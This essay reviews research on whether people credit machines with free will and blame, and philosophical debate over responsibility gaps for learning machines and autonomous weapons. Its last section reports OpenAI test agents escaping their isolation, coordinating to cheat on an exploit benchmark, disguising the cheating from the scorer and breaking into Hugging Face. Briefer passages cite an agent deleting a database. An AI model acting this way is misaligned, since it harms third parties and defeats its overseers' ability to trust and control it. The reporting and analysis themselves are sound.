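In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a flat surface. *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (Astobiza, 2023) reports that only one viewer described the movements in purely geometrical terms. The others told stories in which, for example, the circle chased the small triangle or the large triangle helped it.

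The film shows how little it takes to make shapes look like agents. If someone had redrawn it with the small triangle in another corner, the circle would have moved along the same path without appearing to chase anything.

*Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes similar reactions in infants. Nine-month-olds watched a moving object jump over a barrier. When the experimenters took the barrier away, the infants looked longer if the object still jumped, which suggests they had expected it to go straight across. Eighteen-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if they had seen it respond to other people.

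Astobiza mentions a theory that evolution made people quick to see agents because failing to notice a lion is much more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. If so, people will often see agents where there are none, and a first impression that something is an agent is weak evidence that it is one.

### The robot that found a wallet

People may think something has a goal without thinking it has free will. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) asked 179 people to imagine machines that had computers for brains but looked, talked and acted just like humans. One machine, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet on a café table. Sal returns the wallet in one version and steals it in another.

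Shepherd told some participants that these machines felt pain, experienced emotions, saw colours and consciously deliberated, and told the others that the machines did none of this. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that Sal had acted of his own free will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious one, and it made no difference whether he stole the wallet or returned it. Ratings of whether Sal decided, was in control, was morally responsible and deserved praise or blame followed the same pattern.

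*The Pragmatist Approach* overstates this result when it says people ascribe free will only to robots they presume to be conscious. The average rating of 2.97 is only a little below the middle of the scale, and the ratings varied so much that some participants must have agreed that the non-conscious Sal acted freely. Also, about a quarter of those who read about him did not agree that it made sense to suppose that something without consciousness could behave just like a human, so they may not have imagined the case Shepherd had in mind.

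The wording is also a problem. Sytsma and Snater note in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* that dictionary meanings of "conscious" include "deliberate; intentional". A participant who read that Sal did not consciously deliberate could have taken this to mean that he did not do things on purpose. She would then have a reason to deny him free will that was unrelated to whether he could feel pain.

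### Feeling, caring and learning

*When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, reports two further experiments with students at Georgia State University. In the first, 324 students read about either robots or humans doing the same everyday things, such as shivering in the snow, freeing a dog's trapped paw and hesitating between two breakfast cereals. The students gave the robots lower scores than the humans for free will, moral responsibility, feeling and reasoning.

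In the second experiment, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. This time the descriptions did not mention deliberation. The researchers calculated a free-will score from the students' answers to eight questions, including whether the robots could make choices and whether what they did was up to them. Describing the robots as conscious raised this score by only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, which was barely statistically significant. It had no detectable effect on scores for moral responsibility or reasoning.

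In Shepherd's experiment, consciousness had made a difference of two points on a six-point scale. His mention of deliberation may explain some of the gap, though the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, he asked about one particular act, while Nahmias and his colleagues asked about the robots in general.

To find out why consciousness mattered at all, Nahmias and colleagues used a statistical method called mediation analysis:

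1. Students who read about conscious robots gave them higher scores for free will, for sensations, for basic emotions such as fear, and for moral emotions such as guilt and pride.
2. Among students who had read the same description, those who ascribed more emotion to the robots also ascribed more free will. Sensations, such as experiencing the smell of food, made no significant difference.
3. Once the analysis took emotions into account, the effect of consciousness on free will fell from 0.31 points to almost zero.

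The researchers suggest that a free agent's choices must matter to it, and that things can matter only to something with feelings. Their data fit this idea but do not establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned which students read about conscious robots, not which students believed the robots had emotions. A student who tends to think of robots as people might rate them high on both emotion and free will without basing one rating on the other. A better test would be to describe two conscious robots, only one of which had emotions.

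*The Pragmatist Approach* cites this research to argue that a system that cannot feel guilt or pride cannot be responsible. The results give that argument little support, because consciousness raised the scores for free will but not for responsibility.

Both experiments also varied whether the robots had learned from experience or had been fully programmed in advance. This made no discernible difference to any of the scores. People may still care about the distinction between written code and learning, though. As the researchers point out, the students may have assumed that all robots are fully pre-programmed, and a few sentences may not have changed their minds.

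### Whether the robot could have played another game

In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard tested 32 children aged five to seven. Some watched videos of a robot called Robovie, and others watched a boy called Billy. The children heard that Robovie's programming made it play science games and that Billy played them because his parents were scientists. They then predicted, for three situations, whether Robovie or Billy would play a science game or a history game.

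| Situation | Prediction for Billy | Prediction for Robovie |
|---|---|---|
| Both games are available | Science | Science |
| The science game would upset another child | History | Children split about evenly |
| The science game doesn't work | History | History |

After each prediction, the experimenter asked whether Robovie or Billy "chose to" play that game or "had to". When the science game didn't work, most children said the player had to choose the other one. In the other situations, the children were split. Their answers were similar for Robovie and Billy, so although they were less sure that the robot would spare someone's feelings, they didn't ascribe less choice to it.

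Flanagan and colleagues suggest that compatibilism may come naturally to children, since many of them ascribed choice to Robovie, a programmed robot. But a child who expects Robovie to ignore its programming may not believe that the program determines what it does, and then the child's answer is not evidence of compatibilism. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference between how children see a robot and a boy.

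*Constrained Choice* (2021) compared children of the same ages with adults. In situations without a moral question, the children ascribed similar amounts of free choice to a robot and a human child, while the adults ascribed more to the human. In moral situations, both age groups thought the robot's actions were more constrained than the human's. Flanagan and Kushnir add that adults, unlike children, did not expect the robot to switch games when the science game was unplayable.

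The same review describes an experiment in which researchers asked children aged four to eleven whether a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, could choose to clean the kitchen if it was programmed to clean the bedroom. Children under eight were more likely than older children to say yes. They were also more likely to say that a robot could have chosen not to do something harmful, whereas older children more often said that its programming left it no choice.

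Children may grow out of this belief as they learn how machines work. But Flanagan and Kushnir also think today's children may keep some version of it because they are growing up with machines that talk and respond. Comparing children of different ages at one time can't settle this, so researchers would have to follow the same children into adulthood. They would also need to find out what a four-year-old thinks a program is, which Flanagan and Kushnir had not seen anyone study.

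Astobiza reports that adults ascribe free will to people but not to machines, but his evidence is weak because he had only 25 volunteers in Spain, who gave yes-or-no answers. They read about John sitting in his self-driving car. In one version, his hands are off the wheel, and volunteers were asked whether the car acted freely. In the other, he is touching the wheel, and they were asked whether John acted freely. To test whether people saw minds in machines, Astobiza compared a robot called Sophia with a team of human presenters, so the two versions differed in more than the presence of a machine.

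### A robot that pollutes the water

Many of these experiments asked about free will or choice, but *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) focused on blame and the states of mind that usually justify it. The 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season left many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

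Participants rated the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. Their ratings depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They also ascribed similar amounts of knowledge and desire to all three agents. Stuart and Kneer wondered whether people were using "knew" loosely when they applied it to a robot, so they offered alternatives such as "had information". Participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee or the company. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the relevant versions participants had already read that Jarvis knew.

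Blame followed a different pattern. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Surprisingly, the robot that knew about the pollution received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. That difference was barely statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look beyond the robot for a human who is really responsible.

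In another experiment, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. They thought the AI had done more than the user to cause the losses, deserved more blame, and had been better able to foresee the losses, with average foreseeability ratings of 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. But the user had asked for something harmless, and the story included no developer or company. How much people blame a machine probably depends on who else they can blame. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in some earlier experiments judged machines less harshly than humans, while in others they blamed machines as much or more.

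*It's the AI's fault, not mine* looked at real cases in which AI systems had broken moral norms. People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and blamed the company less. But this could also be because people who wanted to excuse the company credited the AI with more of a mind. So in a second study, the researchers varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. They concluded that seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more.

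People also sometimes blame someone they think did not act freely. In another of Shepherd's experiments, 144 participants judged a story in which a man called Jim punches someone with his left hand, which he cannot consciously control. When the story described Jim as violent and proud of it, participants gave an average of 2.91 out of 6 for free will but 4.23 for blame. When it described him as peace-loving, the averages were 2.14 and 3.20. Shepherd suspects that the description of the violent Jim made people want to blame him. Ratings of blame may therefore partly reflect how much people dislike someone, and the same could happen with machines.

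### What chatbot users say

Psychologists often describe how people perceive minds using two scales, agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensations and feelings). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) traces this division to a 2007 survey in which Gray and colleagues asked about 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers fell along these two scales.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants ascribed moderate agency to chatbots, with an average rating of 3.77. Yet most of them described chatbots in mechanical terms in their explanations, and one called them "nothing more than an elaborate set of code". About 31% attributed control to the people who build and use chatbots, and about 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness. People who give a chatbot a moderate agency rating may therefore mean only that it does a lot by itself, not that it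 has intentions or deserves blame.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked users who was responsible when a chatbot manipulated them. Many blamed the company, some blamed themselves for trusting the chatbot, and others divided the blame between the company and the model. Users more often blamed the model or themselves when they had not noticed the manipulation or had come to see it as normal. In ordinary software, people overwhelmingly blame the company for manipulative designs, such as misleading buttons, because someone obviously put them there.

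The way researchers introduce a chatbot also matters, as the title of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, most people in a study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming said that AI is conscious, though many of the participants in *Who's Sorry Now* volunteered that chatbots are not. Answers about Sal, who behaves exactly like a human being, may not apply to a chatbot on someone's phone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, avoided this problem by asking participants to forget its imaginary cases afterward and rate the systems they actually used, with separate questions about planning, self-control and pain.

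### Are these judgements evidence about machines?

Shepherd told his participants whether Sal was conscious, so their answers help show whether people would call a conscious robot free, but not whether any real robot is conscious or free. Participants in surveys about real chatbots have seldom examined how those systems work. Their answers may be right, but someone with the relevant expertise would still need to examine the systems. People's answers also change with how a chatbot is presented, and children of different ages disagree about the same Roomba, so at least some of these differences must come from the observers.

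The experiments are better evidence of what people mean by "free will" than of what free will is. Shepherd argues that a theory that ignores ordinary views risks changing the subject. If most people would refuse to call anything free unless it had feelings, List would need to explain why he leaves consciousness out of his definition. But he would not have to give the definition up. Most people once counted whales as fish, and biologists had good reasons to disagree. Shepherd also accepts that arguments can outweigh common intuitions. Average responses may also hide differences between people's concepts of free will. In *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will* (2017), Shepherd discusses the idea that the psychology of concepts might explain why disputes about free will last so long.

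However, these judgements may partly settle who counts as responsible if responsibility depends on social practices such as blame. Some things have a status only because people treat them in a certain way. A banknote is money because people accept it, so it would make no sense to say that everyone was wrong about this. Stuart and Kneer call blame a social phenomenon at root and say that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. They add that even if people were mistaken to blame machines, the habit could become widespread enough to gain moral and legal significance. Peter Strawson argued in 1962 that being responsible means being an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Companies may be an example of responsibility that depends on such practices, since Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the company about as much as the employee.

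Blame is only partly like money, because people who blame someone assume certain facts about what that person did and knew. When villagers agreed that a neighbour had ruined the harvest by witchcraft, their agreement did not make her responsible, because she had not done it. A shared practice might settle which facts are necessary, such as whether a responsible agent must be able to feel guilt, but not whether a particular chatbot feels any. Strawson's word "appropriate" also allows for resentment that is common but misplaced.

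The reply works less well for intention, because whether Claude had settled on "rabbit" before it wrote the line did not depend on anyone's attitude to Claude. Free will is harder to classify, because how much control a machine has over what it does is a fact about the machine, but how much control free will requires may depend partly on what people use the concept for.

People do not yet have a settled way of judging whether machines can choose or deserve blame. Adults and young children disagree about whether a robot can choose, and in Stuart and Kneer's experiment, participants assigned blame differently depending on the weather. These judgments could change as today's children grow up. If they still say as adults that a Roomba could have cleaned the kitchen, they might be using one of the weaker senses of "could" that McCarthy described. They would then mean something different by the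 claim, but the Roomba would not have gained any ability.

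## An autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered

Stuart and Kneer suggested that when a robot harms someone, people look for a human to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a case where there may be no such person.

Sparrow imagines an advanced AI system flying a bomber. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, made it clear that they want to surrender, and pose no threat to anyone. In this example, the system knows what the bombs will do and has reasons for dropping them. It has not mistaken the target or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may have wanted to frighten other soldiers or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a charge of war crimes.

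In this story, Sparrow assumes that the weapon has goals, intentions and some ability to choose, all of which were in doubt with Voyager and Claude. The remaining question is whom to blame. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. Sparrow accepts that wars will always include accidents that are nobody's fault. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

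### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. And if the system learns from experience, its decisions may reflect what it has learned more than what its programmers wrote. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

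The officer who ordered the mission seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and has to answer for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this comparison might work for a weapon that is only unpredictable. But unlike a shell, this weapon selects its own target, and the officer's orders influence its decisions but don't fully determine them. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it seems to treat the officer as if he had chosen to kill prisoners.

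An army could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve every attack. Sparrow doubts that this would last. Air combat may become too fast for a person to make the decision in time, and an enemy can jam the radio link between the weapon and its supervisor. Once one country has weapons that don't wait for approval, its rivals will have a strong incentive to copy them. Approval may also mean little if the pilot who gives it relies on a computer display to tell friend from foe.

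Sparrow says that an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target, but he doesn't explain what this "could" means because he doesn't want to settle what free will is. The programmers' excuse depends on what they were able to foresee and control, not on what free will is. Even if the system is fully deterministic, they may be unable to foresee what it will do if it keeps learning in places they have never seen.

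### Lifts, Mars vehicles and the responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had already argued that the makers of learning machines have less of the control on which their responsibility depends. He accepts the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and adds that the practical problem would be the same whatever philosophers concluded about determinism.

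The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by telling her, in the instructions, what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like earlier trouble. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned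 on Mars.

Civilian machines could cause similar problems. A lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower could leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. A robot dog that has learned to gallop to save battery power could run into a child. Such machines learn by trial and error while people are using them, so they will make some errors that even a better engineer could not have prevented. Matthias also says that nobody can read what a neural network has learned the way they can read a program. Researchers can now read some of it, as the rhyme experiments show, but not enough to predict everything a network will do.

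Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be blamed fairly. He is concerned with the people around the machine and doesn't ask whether the lift itself might be to blame. Sparrow, however, considers the weapon and argues that it can't be to blame. If we combine the two arguments, a responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person or machine seems fit to be blamed.

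### Punishing a machine

Sparrow's case against blaming the weapon itself goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who is morally responsible for an act is a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. A treatment counts as punishment only if it makes its target suffer.
3. The weapon cannot suffer.
4. So the weapon is not morally responsible.

An army could lock the weapon in a hangar, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, which might satisfy a desire for revenge. But the dead soldiers' relatives would not accept that a machine was "suffering" because its gears needed oil or it couldn't go online to play chess. Sparrow's test for real suffering is whether people would feel that they had seriously wronged the weapon and owed it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will pass. If one did, losing it in battle would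 be as bad as losing a human soldier, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

The first step is the weak point, because someone can be to blame even if punishment wouldn't affect them. A general who ordered a massacre would be no less to blame if he cared so little about his own fate that prison wouldn't trouble him. Sparrow could reply that the general is still the sort of being that can suffer. Companies are a harder example for him. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, notes that people punish companies with fines, although a company is unlikely to respond as Sparrow's theory requires. The weapon's inability to suffer may make punishing it pointless, but that alone doesn't show that the weapon isn't to blame.

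### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz (2021) makes such an argument in *Moral zombies*. A moral zombie is a philosophical zombie that gives to charity and betrays friends but never feels sympathy, guilt or pain. Véliz thinks that neither a moral zombie nor an algorithm could be a moral agent, because neither has these feelings.

In her view, acting morally requires understanding what one does to others, and nobody can understand hurting someone without knowing what pain feels like. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they have felt other kinds of pain. To a being that feels nothing, a value is just an item on a list, perhaps with a number for its weight. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, it does so because it is following an instruction, not because the person's arms ache, since it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

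Some of Véliz's supporting points are weaker. She says people can reprogram an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. But a user can now change what a language model does next by giving it a reason in ordinary words, though Véliz could reply that the words work as one more instruction. She also says people feel no moral outrage at an algorithm because, given its design and input, it could not have acted otherwise. In a deterministic universe, this would be equally true of a human pilot, given his past and surroundings.

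Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers Véliz directly. She argues that moral agency requires four abilities: to act intentionally, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand them. A being could have all four without experiencing anything. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. People also make moral judgements about experiences they can't share, as when they see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine what it feels.

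Véliz can reply that everyone who makes such judgements has felt something bad and builds on that experience. Semler admits that no existing thing has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she asks why a small amount of experience should make so much difference, when ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what severe depression is like.

The surrendering soldiers make her position more plausible. Killing them was wrong for reasons that had little to do with pain, since a bomb can kill instantly. They had given up the means to defend themselves because they expected their enemies to spare them. A being that had never felt pain could understand this and recognise other betrayals of trust as similar. It is less clear that such a being could care. Semler thinks it could want others to do well, because she takes a desire to be a state that guides action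 and need not involve feeling. Véliz holds that nothing can matter to a being without feelings.

Much of this dispute depends on what "consciousness" means. According to *The Philosophers' Magazine*, in its review *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, Levy holds that a conscious state is one that the mind broadcasts to all its parts. This lets an agent check a planned action against its long-term values, so Levy thinks responsibility requires consciousness. But he means only that the information has to be available. According to Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Levy considers the felt quality of experience entirely unnecessary, a claim that Madva disputes. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, hold that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it.

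Engineers could try to meet Levy's requirement. If the weapon's camera system recognised a white flag but never passed this on to the part that planned attacks, the weapon would have an excuse much like a person's ignorance. In Sparrow's story, the information did reach the part that decided to attack.

To be responsible for its actions, a weapon would need control over them as well as understanding. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies three conditions for responsibility from List and Pettit's work on groups: the agent faces a choice between good and bad options, has the understanding and evidence to judge them, and has the control to choose between them. These conditions don't include suffering or consciousness, and Sparrow's imaginary weapon arguably meets them all. Dai doubts that real AI systems do, because a system can represent moral judgements without being able to act on them.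 For example, a language model on board a bomber might explain why killing prisoners is wrong while a separate program picked the targets.

### Resentment and apology

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Peter Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that people show. With a small child or someone severely mentally ill, we largely set these responses aside and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. Strawson called this the objective attitude. He did not think a belief in determinism could make people adopt it towards everyone.

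Later philosophers, including Gary Watson and Michael McKenna, described blame as something like a conversation. A victim who resents a wrong is demanding a response. The wrongdoer can explain, admit the wrong and apologise, and the victim may then forgive. The bomber seems unable to take part in such an exchange. Its owners would take the objective attitude towards it by grounding it and correcting its software.

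An engineer could give the bomber a language model that apologised to the dead soldiers' relatives, much as the Replit agent apologised after deleting a database. But an apology is supposed to express regret and a commitment to behave differently. The engineer could connect the apology to the weapon's later decisions, so that it spared the next soldiers who surrendered. Regret is harder to supply, and Semler accepts that her argument won't convince anyone whose theory of responsibility treats emotions as central. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A widow might accept an apology from a pilot who had lived with what he did for twenty years, but the bomber has no life of that kind.

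Fenoglio thinks that greater ability would not help, because only the people who use a language model are accountable for what it writes. Tigard is more optimistic. He starts with how people hold others responsible, rather than with what makes someone responsible. Drawing on Watson and David Shoemaker, he separates several kinds of responsibility. A person with psychopathy, for example, may qualify for some but not others. He suggests that people could hold a machine responsible in a limited sense by criticising, correcting or sanctioning it in ways that improve its behaviour. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people, and that sanctions may not work on a machine more intelligent than its owners.

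People could hold the bomber responsible in this sense, and doing so might save the next group of prisoners. But Strawson contrasted correcting and training with resentment. An army that only corrected and trained the bomber would be treating it like a faulty radar, and the relatives would still have nobody to resent.

In a later article, Tigard explained that he had relied on two competing views, one that responsibility consists of facts about the agent and another that it depends on how people react. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate about gaps follows older debates of this kind, and that much of it depends on how important attitudes such as resentment are. Anyone who thinks responsibility consists of facts about the agent has to examine the weapon to find out whether there is a gap. If responsibility depends on reactions, people might partly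 close the gap by changing how they treat machines, though common reactions can be misplaced.

### Floridi and Sanders against Johnson

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think that something can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything. Their broadest definition of an agent includes earthquakes, but in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), a moral agent must be able to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside trigger, change the rules by which it does so, and cause moral good or evil. It does not need free will or a mind, and they call this "mind-less morality".

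Floridi and Sanders also give "accountable" an unusual meaning. An agent is accountable for an evil act if it is the source of the act, but it is responsible only if it also has the right mental states. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which is the source of something good when it saves lives, even though it treats the search as a game. Likewise, the bomber would be accountable for an evil act without being responsible for it. People could then repair, disconnect or delete it without first finding a human at fault. Floridi and Sanders think that people who look only for human culprits will handle such cases badly.

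Véliz objects that operating without human help doesn't make something a moral agent, since a tornado does that too. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a tornado doesn't learn. Véliz also argues that calling something a moral agent already treats it as responsible, and she seems right about ordinary usage. Engineers can ground a dangerous aircraft without calling it a moral agent, and calling a machine one may encourage its builders to think they aren't responsible.

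In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that an agent's action begins with a freely formed intention to act, and that computer systems have no such intentions. But designers build a system to do certain things and users direct it towards their own ends, so its behaviour, unlike a rock's, still reflects their purposes even when nobody is watching it. Johnson therefore calls computer systems moral entities. She thinks we have to consider the designer, the system and the user together to judge what a system does.

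Neither side would blame the bomber, but they would begin an inquiry differently. Floridi and Sanders would let investigators call the bombing evil and the bomber its source before they knew anything about the people involved. Johnson would insist that the bomber's behaviour can't be understood without considering those people. Her approach looks better for existing weapons, because their purposes come from people. Sparrow's bomber is harder for her because he stipulates that it had its own reasons, such as revenge. Johnson could reject that description or say that the bomber's purposes still came from its makers, though that second reply would lead back to the dispute about design and manipulation.

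### Blame for sending the weapon

Perhaps there is no responsibility gap, because people can be to blame for using something they can't control. A man who releases a tiger in a crowded market doesn't know whom it will attack and can't call it back. He is still to blame, because those are the reasons he shouldn't have released it.

Matthias considers something like this but gives it too little weight. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He also mentions that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform well, but thinks this doesn't help because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. Yet people often answer for risks without knowing which harm will result. A brewer who knows that one bottle in a thousand will explode is to blame for selling them, even without knowing which one it will be. Tigard's article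 cites Johnson's later view that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on human choices. For example, engineers can decide to keep records of a weapon's decisions or to leave out functions that they can't test.

Sparrow's conclusion that it is unethical to deploy these weapons also helps to fill the gap. If he is right, a government that knows his reasons and deploys one anyway has done something wrong, and people can blame it for that.

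Sparrow objects that it would be unfair to hold a commander *entirely* responsible for acts he didn't control. But we can still hold him partly responsible. He may be guilty of recklessness, which is different from choosing to kill prisoners.

The case is harder if the commander wasn't reckless. Suppose years of testing had shown that the bomber was better than human pilots at recognising a surrender, so he had every reason to trust it. If he had trusted a human pilot on equally good evidence and she had bombed the column, she would be to blame rather than him. He is just as innocent when he trusts the machine, but there is no pilot to blame. Sparrow is right that there is a gap in responsibility here, although it is much narrower than the one he describes. The gap may also be acceptable if the machine kills fewer prisoners. Sparrow would disagree, because he thinks respect for enemies requires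 someone to answer for their deaths even if fewer of them die.

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever such a weapon did. That would give the dead soldiers' relatives someone to question, and it might make the volunteer more careful about where the weapon was sent. But, like a mother who pays for a window her son broke, she wouldn't be guilty of something she neither did nor could have prevented.

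John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option involves a serious wrong, as in deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. He suggests that handing such a choice to a machine could relieve a person of the burden of making it. This argument doesn't apply to the surrendering soldiers, because the bomber could have spared them without doing anything wrong.

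### Child soldiers and a young bank robber

Sparrow compares his weapon to a child soldier. Child soldiers make many decisions in battle, and their commanders don't fully control them, but the children are too young to be fully responsible. He thinks there may be nobody responsible when they kill civilians. Autonomous weapons would similarly be too independent to count as tools but not capable enough to take the blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent idea of these weapons. Sparrow could reply that the idea is coherent, because children also make real decisions without being fully responsible for them.

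Sven Nyholm uses a similar example to support the opposite conclusion. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child may do most of the work while the adult watches, ready to step in if something goes wrong, but we would still hold the adult responsible. Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car or a military robot is a limited kind of agent that pursues goals within a narrow area and follows rules. But he thinks it acts in collaboration with the people who start it, supervise it and set its goals, rather than alone.

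Nyholm looks for the responsible people by asking who can start and stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who monitors it and who can update it. The answers point mostly to the driver if a car requires its driver to watch the road, and more to the company if a company monitors the car and keeps improving it. For the bomber, they point to the commander who chose the mission and the people who maintain the software. If the enemy had jammed the radio link, nobody could have stopped the attack, but someone had still decided to launch an aircraft that might lose contact.

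A real case partly supports both philosophers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. As Nyholm would expect, the adult was held responsible for what he had done with the children. But he wasn't convicted of the killings they carried out, so the case doesn't show that an adult is to blame for every decision a child soldier makes.

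Nyholm's account is easiest to accept when the machine serves its commander's ends, but Sparrow's bomber may have been taking revenge, which nobody had asked it to do. Suppose the child in the bank shoots a cashier after the adult has told him not to hurt anyone. We would still blame the adult for bringing him, because a child can't be relied on to understand what a gun does to someone's life. If the accomplice were a grown man, much more of the blame would fall on him. His share of the blame depends on how much he understands, not on how independently he acts. A bomber that became far more capable without understanding any better why it must spare prisoners would be like a stronger child, and the commander who sent it would deserve more blame.

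## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software, but nobody had told the agents to attack the platform. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There is far more evidence about motive here than in the case of the deleted PocketOS database, because investigators could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other as they worked.

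Much of that evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day as their findings.

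### Cheating on an impossible test

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible, because not every weakness is serious enough to let an attacker in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

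OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. Some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task. They could have submitted their flags then, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging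 Face grew out of that search and did not improve their scores.

### The motive METR inferred

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. The investigators had AI programs read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The programs tagged every reason for joining that they detected, so one agent could have several tags.

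| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

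The programs classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of these agents, and as finding solutions or records for about 30%.

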